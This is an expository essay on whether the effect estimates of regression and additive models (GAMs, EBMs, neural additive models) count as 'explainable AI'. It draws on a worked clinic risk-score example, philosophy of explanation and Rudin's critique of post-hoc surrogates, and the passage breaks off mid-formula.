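# Do a regression model's effect estimates count as explanations? Additive models and the label "explainable AI"

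## Regression effects and how they came to be called explainable AI

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why a system gave a particular output. Most of the work concerns neural networks and other models that nobody can understand just by reading them. Researchers also apply the label to some much older and simpler tools, including linear regression and its descendants. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists the neural additive model, a modern descendant of linear regression, under "inherently explainable methods", alongside ordinary regression models.

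Each of these models gives every input's effect on the prediction as a number or a curve. People disagree about whether these effect estimates count as explanations, and the debate is hard to follow without a few definitions from statistics.

### A risk score with two inputs

A regression model is a formula that predicts an outcome from one or more inputs, with constants chosen to fit past data. More exactly, it estimates the expected outcome at given values of the inputs. The linear version multiplies each input by a fixed number, the coefficient, and adds up the products. Suppose a clinic scores its patients' risk of some disease this way:

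score = 20 + 0.5 · age + 8 · smoker

Here "smoker" is 1 for a smoker and 0 for anyone else. The patients' mean age is 50 and a quarter of them smoke, so the average score is 20 + 25 + 2 = 47. A smoker aged 60 scores 20 + 30 + 8 = 58, which is 11 points above average. Age accounts for 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 5 of those points and smoking for 8 × (1 − 0.25) = 6.

The coefficient of smoking is 8, which is the difference in score between a smoker and a non-smoker of the same age, and it is the same for every patient. Smoking contributes +6 to this patient's score because the contribution is measured from the average patient, whose value for smoking is 0.25. For a non-smoker, the contribution is −2. A contribution therefore applies to one prediction and is measured from a stated baseline. If the baseline were an imaginary non-smoker aged zero, this patient's contributions would be +30 for age and +8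 for smoking, and the score would still be 58.

A shape function gives one input's contribution at each of its values. For age, it is a straight line that passes through zero at 50 and rises half a point a year, so the contribution is −10 at age 30 and +5 at age 60. For smoking, it has only two values, −2 and +6.

Straight lines are a restriction, and the generalized additive model (GAM) drops it. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each product of coefficient and input with a curve of any smooth shape. In the notation that later papers use, with K inputs, the model is

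g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and each f is the shape function of one input. The convention is to shift every f so that it averages zero over the data, which makes zero on each graph mean "no different from average". A linear regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. The case for reading the height of a curve as a contribution rests on this structure. As *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) puts it, a single feature decides each value and the model's output is the sum of the values.

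In one of the 1986 examples, which used data on 157 heart transplant patients, the fitted curve for age suggested that the relative risk of death stayed roughly level up to about 45 and then rose sharply. A conventional model with a squared term for age can only fit a parabola, so it showed the risk falling and then rising, "perhaps misleadingly" in the words of Hastie and Tibshirani. They added that the data were too few to distinguish between the two fits.

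The g in the formula is the link function, a fixed transformation between the sum and the outcome. In the clinic's score it leaves the sum unchanged. A model of a yes-or-no outcome needs one because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, and a plain sum can fall outside that range. The usual choice is the logit, which makes the contributions add up exactly to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Few people think in log-odds, and the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 90% only to 96%.

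Some predictions cannot be split into one curve per input. Suppose smoking does more harm to older patients, and the clinic adds the term 0.2 · age · smoker. Smoking now raises the score by 14 points at age 30 and by 20 at age 60, so no single number describes its effect. Statisticians call the part of a prediction that depends on inputs jointly and cannot be divided between them an interaction. A product in the formula does not always mean that inputs interact. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) give the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The first term equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so x₁ and x₃ do not interact, but x₂ and x₃ do because the second term cannot be written as such a sum.

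### Black boxes and the additive form of their explanations

A black box is a model whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow, or is secret. If the clinic replaced its formula with a deep neural network, it would still get a score for each patient but would have no coefficients to read. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model that a separate method produces after training. Two methods dominate the literature:

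- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, collects the black box's predictions for many altered copies of one case and fits a small linear model to them, whose weights serve as the explanation.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides one prediction into contributions by averaging how much it changes when an input joins each possible set of the others.

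Like a regression, LIME and SHAP both return a list of signed amounts to add up, and LIME runs a regression to produce its list. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods shared this additive form. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes the assumption of "additive interpretability" as foundational in the explainable AI community, including in its metrics. One common metric scores an explanation by how well an additive approximation captures how the output changes when the inputs change.

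This helps explain why regression is so readily called explainable AI. If a sum of effects can explain a neural network, then a model that is already a sum of effects would seem to be its own explanation, with no approximation error. Lundberg and Lee wrote in passing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", before turning to complex models, which can't serve as their own explanations. People who build additive models have made this idea their selling point.

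### From additive models to explainable ones

In 1986, Hastie and Tibshirani promoted additive models for a different reason. They were statisticians writing for statisticians, and smoothing methods break down with many inputs because any given case has too few near neighbours to average over. Estimating one curve per input avoids this problem. Their procedure, backfitting, subtracts the current curves of all the other inputs from the outcome, smooths what is left against the input in question, and moves to the next input, repeating until the fit stops improving. The result, they wrote, allows "easier interpretations of the contributions of each variable". They had in mind an analyst studying patients, who could use the curves to describe data, make predictions, and see how a variable might be transformed.

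Computer scientists took up the models a generation later, this time as an alternative to accurate models that users could no longer interpret. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) opens with this complaint and offers GAMs as models that "can be easily interpreted by users". The phrase "shape functions" comes in here, as a name for the models' curves. Of the fitting methods the paper compares, gradient boosting did best. It builds a curve from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so the curve can have sudden jumps that the older smooth curves could not.

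A year later, Lou and colleagues called GAMs "the gold standard for intelligibility" among models with one-input terms, but conceded that GAMs were much less accurate than unrestricted models. They attributed the gap to missing interactions, so they added a few functions of two inputs, which a reader can still read as a heat map, and developed a fast test for finding the pairs worth adding. The extended model, GA²M, came close to the best unrestricted models in accuracy on their datasets and sometimes beat them. This result strongly influenced later work because it suggested that black-box models might not be necessary for tabular data.

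Around 2018, "explainable" began to appear in the models' names, where the usual word had been "intelligible". In *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018) at the bank Wells Fargo presented a neural network that adds up curves, each a function of a weighted combination of the inputs. They said it gives "a parsimonious explanation of the relationship between the features and the output". Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft then released *InterpretML*, a software package with a fast implementation of GA²M, which they called the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) and described as "highly intelligible and explainable".

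An EBM trains on one input at a time, cycling through the inputs in very small steps so that their order does not matter. The finished model is a set of lookup tables. To score a patient, it looks up one value per input, adds the values, and applies the link. Nori and colleagues reported that on a dataset about adults' incomes, an EBM and LightGBM, a widely used black box made of boosted trees, both scored 0.928 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, scored 0.907.

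Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, gave each input its own small neural network in place of the trees. They also made the strongest form of the claim, writing that plots of the shape functions are "not just an explanation but an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. That is literally true for this kind of model, and for the clinic's score, where the line for age, the two points for smoking and the 47 are the whole computation. Additive models lose some accuracy, and how much depends on the data. Predicting house prices in California, the additive networks had a typical error of 0.562, against 0.728 for linear regression and 0.492 for an unrestricted deep network. Agarwal and colleagues added in a footnote that linear models and GAMs are interpretable only if their inputs are.

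In the same period, *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020; journal version 2021) adopted the Wells Fargo name in its subtitle, "An Explainable Neural Network", and its conclusion calls the model "intrinsically explainable". The model has one subnetwork per input and one per selected pair of inputs, and it prunes effects that contribute little. The paper contrasts it with post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, which examine a model from outside. When the model is trained on hourly bike rentals in Washington, the hour of the day accounts for 39% of the variation in its effects, with peaks around 8 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. Readers can check this against what they know about rush hour, and such checks are a large part of these models' appeal.

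People who only use the models have adopted the vocabulary too. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a medical paper on detecting multiple sclerosis from eye scans, uses an EBM, which is explainable in the sense that its curves measure how each feature contributes to the prediction. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits EBMs with "exact local explanations for individual predictions", meaning the list of contributions for one case. Even a survey about language models, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), starts from GAMs as early examples of a design in which "the explanation is inseparable from the computation itself".

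Papers on the newest models still call them explainable, some applying the label more loosely and others more strictly. In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) promise "transparent, feature-level explanations" from a model that is no longer strictly additive. The model has several small networks for each input, and a gate that depends on all the inputs sets the weight of each network. The contributions still sum to the prediction, but the contribution of age, for example, may now depend on whether the patient smokes, so the graph for age shows a band of possible values instead of one curve.

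By contrast, Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves and heat maps of EBMs and similar models, which are promoted as readable, are so jagged that a practitioner "cannot meaningfully interpret them". Koike replaces them with a short sum of smooth hills and valleys, each over at most two inputs. For one passenger in the *Titanic* data, the model adds a constant of −0.010 and three component values of 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total is about −1.92 in log-odds, or a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died. On bike rentals, a version with 15 components had an error of 66, compared with about 100 for one-input GAMs and 49 for an EBM with pairs. Koike says the component values are free of the "reliability issues" of SHAP because they are the amounts the model actually adds.

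Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) review the same line of models in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* and argue for "restraint" in calling them interpretable or fit for safety-critical use.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic for the smoker aged 60, which anyone can check: 47 + 5 + 6 = 58. Three questions remain. The first is what the +6 explains, which could be the formula's output, a pattern in the clinic's records, or the reason this patient is in danger. The second is whether it explains that thing correctly, given that Zhang and colleagues show models with quite different effects predicting about equally well. The third is whether "explainable AI" is the right name for a formula that a reader can follow without help, or whether that name should be kept for methods that explain something else.

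## What is being explained: the model, the data or the outcome

An effect estimate might explain the prediction, the pattern in the data or the outcome itself. These are easy to confuse because in a simple case one number seems to explain all three. A small change to the clinic's formula makes the difference clear.

Suppose the clinic never asks whether patients smoke, but the receptionist notes who carries a cigarette lighter. Suppose too that the old formula, with its 8 points for smoking, gives the patients' true risk, and that at every age 80% of the patients with lighters smoke, against 5% of the rest. Given enough records, a linear regression on age and lighters will arrive at

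score = 20.4 + 0.5 · age + 6 · lighter

The 6 is the 8 points for smoking multiplied by the difference in smoking rates (0.80 − 0.05). A 60-year-old patient with a lighter scores 56.4.

The lighter's 6 points fully explain why this patient scores 56.4 and not 50.4. They also describe a pattern in the records, where patients with lighters have an average risk 6 points higher than patients of the same age without them. But the lighter doesn't make anyone ill. If a nurse took it away, the patient's score would drop by 6 points, but their actual risk of falling ill would not change.

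A coefficient can also explain a model's predictions but misdescribe the data. If a programmer typed 60 in place of 6, the coefficient would account exactly for every score the software produced, but it would not match the records. A model with the wrong shape has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If risk stays level up to age 45 and then climbs, as Hastie and Tibshirani's curve for heart transplant patients suggested, a straight line will still add half a point for every year from 20 to 45, so the coefficient will correctly describe the model's scores but imply a rise in risk that patients of those ages don't have.

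Most writers on explainable AI use "explanation" to mean an explanation of the prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that the word in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the terminology misleading. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, put the word in quotation marks when they use it in the field's sense and reserve "scientific explanation" for justifications based on causes, domain knowledge or experimental evidence. They criticize post-hoc explanation of deep networks, but the distinction applies equally to the lighter.

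Other writers use the same words differently. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses "explainability" to mean the ability to extract knowledge from a model by connecting it to what the field already knows, and "interpretability" to refer only to the model's structure. A formula with a known form and parameters tuned to simulations is interpretable in this sense, but explaining it takes domain knowledge. Even the Standard Model of particle physics has parameters whose origins nobody has explained. By this usage, the clinic's 0.5 points a year is interpretable but not explained until somebody connects it to the biology of ageing.

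An explanation of the prediction alone can still be useful. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) cites a study of neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor learns nothing about Covid-19 from this, but has a strong reason not to use the networks in another hospital.

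### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Philosophers of science have argued about explanation since the late 1940s. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, complain that machine learning researchers have reinvented ideas from that work instead of drawing on it.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from true statements, at least one of which is a law. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet near. The clinic's original score fits this pattern well. The formula holds for every patient, and this patient is 60 and smokes, so the score is 58. But the formula is a law only about how the clinic's software calculates scores. As a statement about disease, it just summarises past patients, so the deduction explains the score but not the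 outcome.

Hempel later added a version for chance events, in which a statistical law makes the event more probable. A mutated BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer in this sense because it raises the probability of the disease. But a lighter also raises the probability of disease in the clinic's example, and hardly anyone would accept it as the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues report that critics trace such irrelevant explanations to Hempel's neglect of causation.

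James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that a successful explanation shows how the thing explained would have been different if an intervention had changed something else. By this standard, the lighter's coefficient explains the score, because changing the entry on the form from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 6. It does not explain the disease, because taking away the lighter itself has no effect on the disease. The coefficient of 8 for smoking might explain both, but only under conditions that can't be checked with a regression alone.

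Much of the literature on explainable AI looks to psychology and the social sciences instead, and treats an explanation as an answer to a person's why-question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, name a 2019 survey by Tim Miller as an example. The right answer from a model's coefficients then depends on who is asking and what they are comparing. If the smoker aged 60 wants to know why her score is 58 when the average is 47, the answer is 5 points for age and 6 for smoking. If she wants to know why it is 58 when her brother, a non-smoker aged 64, scores 52, the answer is 8 points for smoking, less 2 because she is younger. Both answers come from the same formula, but neither answers the other question. If she wants to know why she is at risk, her question is about her body, and the formula may not help.

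Other philosophers focus on understanding. Many of them agree with Erasmus and colleagues that understanding something requires an explanation of it plus a further condition that depends on the person. Henk de Regt's condition is that a scientist must be able to see roughly what a theory implies without doing the exact calculation. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, apply this idea to machine learning and describe interpretability, very roughly, as the degree to which people understand an algorithm.

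A linear coefficient does very well by this standard. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, points out that only in a linear model does the same change in an input produce the same change in the output everywhere. Anyone who knows how much ten extra years of age change one patient's score therefore knows how much they change every patient's score.

The choice between these accounts matters a good deal for regression. Erasmus and colleagues apply Hempel's account to an 18-layer neural network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network's rating can be deduced from all its weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule of choosing the most probable category. They conclude that such networks are already explainable, and that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. Complexity makes it harder to understand, but "you can explain things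 you cannot understand". They admit that many explanations will be unsatisfying on this view. It also means that being explainable doesn't distinguish the clinic's formula from a deep network, so any advantage the formula has must lie in how easily people understand it.

### Explanations as statistics of functions

Bordt and colleagues (ICML 2025) think the field should stop asking what counts as an explanation. They compare explanation methods to ordinary statistics. A mean reduces a large dataset to one number, and an explanation method similarly summarizes a function too complicated to take in.

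They start with a statistic of a probability distribution, which is any rule that turns a distribution into a number or a short list of numbers. The mean and the median are examples, and so are the coefficients of the linear model that best approximates the distribution. They then define a statistic of a function as a rule of the form

F : 𝓕(ℝᵈ) × 𝓟(ℝᵈ) × ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ

Here 𝓕(ℝᵈ) is the set of all functions of d inputs that return a number, 𝓟(ℝᵈ) is the set of all distributions of those inputs, and the last ℝᵈ is a single case. The rule takes a model, a population and a patient, and returns k numbers. Its output need not depend on the population or the patient. The definition covers SHAP values and LIME, as well as a model's error rate, its slope at a point, measures of fairness, and the nearest case that gets a different decision.

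The +6 for the smoker aged 60 is a statistic of this kind. It depends on the formula (which supplies the 8), the population (a quarter of whom smoke) and the patient (who smokes). The 8 alone can be read either as the slope of the clinic's formula, which is a statistic of a function, or as the coefficient of the best linear approximation to the records, which is a statistic of a distribution. The two agree when the clinic has fitted the right kind of model properly, but a mistake like the programmer's typing error can make them differ. Neither definition covers what would happen if somebody intervened, so inferring the cause of a disease from either statistic takes further assumptions.

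A well-defined statistic can still be useless, so Bordt and colleagues add a second definition. A statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. They concede that nobody can strictly prove that a statistic meets this definition, because the intuitive concept is informal, but they describe two ways to argue for it. One is to show that several independent attempts to formalise a concept are equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. The other is to list the properties that any formalisation must have and show that only one candidate has them all.

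They think most methods that score features by importance fail this test. The methods are all used to identify which features matter to a prediction, but they give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same concept. The clinic's coefficient does much better on a narrow enough question. The 8 is how much higher the score would be if this person smoked and nothing else changed. It does not measure how important smoking is, which could mean several things.

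Bordt and colleagues use GAMs to illustrate what they want researchers to ask instead. By inspecting a GAM, a reader can answer "Are patients with pneumonia rated as high-risk?" and work out how the prediction would change if the inputs changed. The reader cannot tell whether the model would discriminate against a historically disadvantaged group once in use, because that also depends on the population. For example, if half of one group smokes and a tenth of another, and their ages are alike, the clinic's formula will score the first group 8 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 3.2 points higher on average, but those smoking rates are not in the formula. Fairness measures take the population into account, and Bordt and colleagues recommend using them directly instead of trying to infer fairness from an explanation.

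Scientists have used p-values for generations and still often mistake them for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues expect worse confusion over explanation methods, many of which have no valid interpretation. The mistakes they list include assuming that a feature with a contribution of zero is irrelevant to the prediction and that explanations reveal causes in the real world. They expect most explanations to help mainly experts.

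Bordt and colleagues reject the view that a system's explanations should resemble the ones people give of their own behaviour, so that users could ask it for its reasons and understand it as they would a coworker. They write that researchers seldom state this view openly, but that it underlies the hope that explanations will produce trust, successful collaboration or a general understanding of the model. They consider the resemblance superficial and suspect that the word "explanation" encourages the comparison. But they agree with the view's supporters that research should start from questions users actually have.

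Their definition of a statistic is too broad to separate explanations from anything else, since an error rate satisfies it as well as a SHAP value does. Whether a statistic counts as an explanation therefore depends on its interpretation, and so on the question somebody wants answered. This seems right for effect estimates, and it also suggests how to answer a more basic complaint about them.

### Does reading a formula back explain anything?

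The complaint is that the effects in an additive model are trivial. A sceptic could put it like this:

1. An explanation has to add something to the thing it explains.
2. The thing to explain is the score of 58.
3. The score is, by definition, the result of the formula: 20 + 0.5 × 60 + 8 × 1.
4. The effects are the terms of that formula, measured from a different starting point.
5. So the effects restate the score and do not explain it.

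Erasmus and colleagues would deny the opening premise. In their view, the deduction makes something an explanation, whether or not anyone learns from it. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Restating 20 + 30 + 8 as 47 + 5 + 6 is a small example. The new sum explains the same score with parts that show how the patient compares with the average.

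One reply, which doesn't depend on any theory of explanation, is that the formula produces the score but nobody can recover the formula from the score. A non-smoker aged 76 also scores 58, so a doctor who sees only the scores will think the two patients are alike. Age adds 5 points and smoking status adds 6 to the smoker's score, while age adds 13 and smoking status subtracts 2 for the non-smoker, so only the smoker could lower the score by quitting.

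The sceptic is right that the doctor could have read the contributions off the formula, but a person can have the formula without knowing the answer to every question about it. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz treat explanations as queries about a model's individual decisions. One query is for the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other inputs take. Another is for the fewest inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision.

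Suppose the clinic calls in everyone who scores above 48. The smoker aged 60 gets a call, and her age alone guarantees it, because even a non-smoker of 60 scores 50. Smoking alone would not be enough, because a smoker of 30 scores only 43. Her age is therefore the smallest sufficient reason for the call, although smoking contributes more to her score. She would still be called if she quit smoking, but not if she were under 40. These facts are consistent with the contributions of +5 and +6, but they are not obvious from them.

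To check whether some of the inputs are enough to guarantee a decision, one fixes them, gives every other input the value least favourable to that decision, and sees whether the decision stays the same. This is quick with two inputs, and it is also easy when each input has a short list of possible values or when the curves are the classical smooth ones. *Additive Models Explained* proves that the check is intractable in the worst case for neural additive models and EBMs with continuous inputs, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP. This is because finding the worst value of even a single curve can be hard when a neural network or a large set of trees defines it. The difficulty suggests that the result is more than a restatement of the model.

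The same result counts against some of the praise for additive models. If an explanation is an answer to a query, the list of effects only provides the information needed to work out that answer, and a reader of the curves may still have much to work out. The sceptic is also right about one question, since telling someone which number the formula assigns to smoking only repeats part of the formula.

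### A lookup table and 5,000 terms

Suppose the clinic replaces its formula with a table that has one row for each combination of age, from 18 to 90, and smoking status. One of the 146 rows gives a smoker aged 60 a score of 58. Here the sceptic is right that reading out the row is an empty explanation of the score.

Unlike a single row, the whole table shows what the score would have been for a different patient, which is the kind of information Woodward's account requires. If the clinic filled in the table from its old formula, comparing rows also shows that smokers score exactly 8 points more than non-smokers at all 73 ages, and that each extra year adds exactly half a point. No single row contains either fact. Those two numbers and one starting score are enough to reproduce all 146 entries. If the entries were arbitrary, the table could not be shortened this way.

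An additive model is therefore a substantive claim that a function breaks up into separate parts. The difference in size between an additive model and a complete table grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs of 50 values each, a complete table needs nearly 100 quadrillion rows, while an EBM without pairs needs 500 entries. For a related reason, Räz counts only small decision trees as interpretable. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and one that may grow without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly.

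A linear model with 5,000 terms has the opposite problem. Each coefficient means the same as it would in a model with two terms, and a reader can still see immediately how its input affects the prediction. But someone reading one coefficient a second would need 83 minutes to read them all, and would remember few of them. If the contributions to a prediction were all about the same size, a chart of the top ten would cover 0.2% of the total.

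Turning to queries does not always help. Take a checklist of 5,000 yes-or-no items that flags anyone with at least 2,500 yes answers. For a person with 3,000, the smallest sufficient reason is a set of 2,500 of those answers. A computer can find such a set instantly, and it is correct, but nobody could take it in. Yet the model as a whole is very easy to understand, because it only counts. It would be much harder to understand if each item had its own weight. The number of terms is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a model is to understand. It also matters whether someone can describe the model briefly.

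Räz reaches a similar view by comparing linear models, trees, GAMs and a method that combines features of the first two. A model becomes less interpretable as it gains inputs, grows in size, and has less regular curves or more complex interactions. It can be simple in one of these respects and complex in another. A small tree may contain interactions among several inputs and still be easy to follow, while a GAM has no interactions but may have very irregular curves. Räz therefore treats interpretability as a matter of degree and doubts that a single scale could rank every model, but allows that people may stop understanding a model altogether once it has too many inputs.

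In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan draws a more radical conclusion from this kind of variety. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no clear meaning and challenges the widespread agreement that machine learning has an important black box problem. Räz replies with a comparison to mathematics. Different theorems need different methods of proof, yet mathematicians can usually tell whether a given proof works. Similarly, readers understand a GAM and a tree by different means, but in each case it is clear enough what they have understood.

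Grote would settle the matter by purpose, treating opacity as a problem when it stops somebody from achieving an aim. In medicine, Grote mainly considers two aims, checking that a model will work on new patients and helping clinicians decide when to overrule it. Even simple kinds of model can be opaque, since a decision tree with enough branches becomes hard to follow as a whole. By Grote's standard, the 5,000-term model may suit a pharmacologist who wants to check the sign of one drug's coefficient against what is known about the drug, but it would be of little use to a doctor with ten minutes to decide whether to trust the score.

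## Interpretable or explainable: the objection to the label

A critic can accept that a regression's effects are informative and still object to calling them explainable AI. The critic takes the term to mean an account of a model that people cannot read. The clinic's formula is the model itself, and anyone can read it, so its effects are not explanations in that sense. The term also implies that somebody has solved a difficult problem. A lender that advertises "explainable AI" but uses an ordinary logistic regression is taking credit for making a model readable when it already was.

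This argument depends on what "explainable AI" means, and researchers disagree about that. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of a narrow meaning. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she describes an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that people can use or understand it, while explainable machine learning adds a second model to explain a black box. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) call "explainable artificial intelligence" a misleading term for these two very different things and deny that interpretable machine learning is a subset of it. They add that sparse linear models don't need SHAP or LIME, because readers already know which variables the model uses and how.

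### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin's main argument, that "Explanations must be wrong," is about surrogate models, the simple models that people fit to a black box's predictions to explain it. If a surrogate matched the black box on every possible input, people could use the surrogate instead, and the black box would be unnecessary. So if the black box is necessary, any readable surrogate must differ from it on some inputs.

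How much this matters depends on how often the surrogate and the black box differ. Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to rely on any of them. Rudin concludes that the user cannot trust the black box either, but that doesn't follow, because a hospital might have good evidence from a clinical trial that the black box works, even if the explanations are poor. Anyone who can run both models on a patient can at least see whether they agree about that patient.

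But a surrogate can get the right answer from the wrong inputs, so agreement with the original model is not enough. Suppose the clinic keeps its original formula secret, and a journalist obtains the patients' ages and scores and a list of who carries a lighter. As in the earlier example, a linear regression of the scores on age and lighters gives 20.4 + 0.5 · age + 6 · lighter. This surrogate comes within two points of the real score for 91% of the patients, who are the smokers with lighters and the non-smokers without them. But the secret formula has no term for lighters, so attributing 6 points of a patient's score to a lighter is wrong about how the clinic calculated the score, even if the total is nearly right. In Rudin's example, therefore, at most 90% of the explanations could be faithful, and possibly none are.

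Rudin's real-world example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica had the scores, ages, criminal histories, sex and race of thousands of people, but not the formula. It fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the coefficient for race was significantly different from zero, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

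Rudin and Carlson (2019) reply in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that the COMPAS score seems to follow a curve with age, and that machine learning methods give no evidence for ProPublica's claim once the analysis allows for the curve. A straight line fits the scores poorly at some ages, and if racial groups differ in age, the coefficient for race can absorb some of that error. This doesn't show that the score is independent of race, and Rudin and colleagues still describe its dependence on race as unclear.

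Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. For example, the journalist's coefficient correctly summarises the predictions, since patients with lighters score 6 points more, on average, than other patients of the same age. But it does not explain any of those predictions, because no patient's score is higher as a result of having a lighter.

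The argument applies only to explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, which Rudin describes as the most common kind. A narrower statement about a black box can be exactly true. If a bank tells an applicant that its neural network would have approved the loan had she owed $1,000 less, anyone with access to the network can check this by changing one number. Rudin objects that such statements leave too much out, since another change might have been easier for the applicant to make, but that doesn't make them false.

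These criticisms don't apply to a regression's own effects. The +6 for the smoker aged 60 comes from the clinic's formula itself, not an imitation of it, so it cannot disagree with the formula or rely on different inputs. Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". So Rudin accepts a regression's effects as explanations and objects only to classifying the regression as explainable AI.

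### Narrow and broad meanings

Several other writers use the term as Rudin does. In her blog post *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) quotes a *Science* article in which Babic and colleagues contrast explainable AI with interpretable AI. They define explainable AI as offering rationales for black-box predictions after the fact, and call its apparent advantage "fool's gold". Mayo notes that the usual example of an interpretable model is a linear regression, perhaps one that uses grades and test scores to judge whether a student is ready for graduate school. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also separates the two areas, defining explainable AI as research on explaining an AI system's decision and interpretable machine learning as research on creating interpretable models. It calls combinations of the two comprehensible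 AI.

The broad meaning covers both. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in an earlier survey also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call an AI explainable to a given audience if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". They count any means of reducing a model's complexity as an XAI approach, so choosing a regression over a neural network would qualify. But they also link explainability to techniques that convert an uninterpretable model into an explainable one, which is closer to Rudin's meaning.

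Recent surveys mostly follow the broad usage. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers can achieve explainability either with interpretable models, including linear and logistic regression and GAMs, or with post-hoc methods. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) notes that some studies treat interpretable AI as a branch of explainable AI, but does not distinguish the two itself. Mumuni and Mumuni, in the 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, explain the difference and then use the words interchangeably, "as is commonly practiced in the literature". The technology site Built In also follows the broad usage in *What Is Explainable AI?*, which lists logistic regression among the models that are themselves the explanations.

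In *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Min, Song and colleagues (2024) use "explainable AI" in almost the opposite way to Rudin. They describe it as an effort to develop models that predict accurately and also provide explanations, and they say such models are often called "white box" or "glass box". Rudin does not count white-box models as explainable AI.

The history of the term doesn't settle what it should mean. Rudin and colleagues date it to about 2016 and trace it to work on approximating black boxes, whereas *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* dates it to 2004. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, David Gunning's Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, aimed to create techniques that "produce more explainable models" and keep their performance high. A readable model that predicts well would meet that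 goal without any surrogate. The narrow meaning may be clearer, but its defenders can't claim that others have departed from an agreed definition.

### Regression as the remedy

Some people with a background in statistics would rather replace black boxes than explain them. Rudin, who holds a post in statistical science, proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin argues that such a model usually exists for tabular data with meaningful columns, and that it is often a logistic regression or something similar.

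Rudin gives the example of a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning run by the credit-scoring company FICO. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin's group instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted as well as black boxes on the FICO data, and the additive model won the company's recognition prize even though it was not explainable machine learning in her sense.

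Mayo wants tests, but takes no side on whether to explain black boxes or replace them. Many explanation methods come with no error rates, so users don't know how often to expect a wrong answer. Mayo suggests using parametric statistical models, such as ordinary regression, more often because analysts can test the models' assumptions. Mayo also doubts that interpretability shows a model has been validated.

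Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, takes the opposite approach from Rudin. Ghidini is a statistician who assumes that black boxes are here to stay and offers statistical quantities as definitions of what explains them. One example is

I(Xⱼ) = E[ d( s(Xⱼ), s(X̃ⱼ) ) ]

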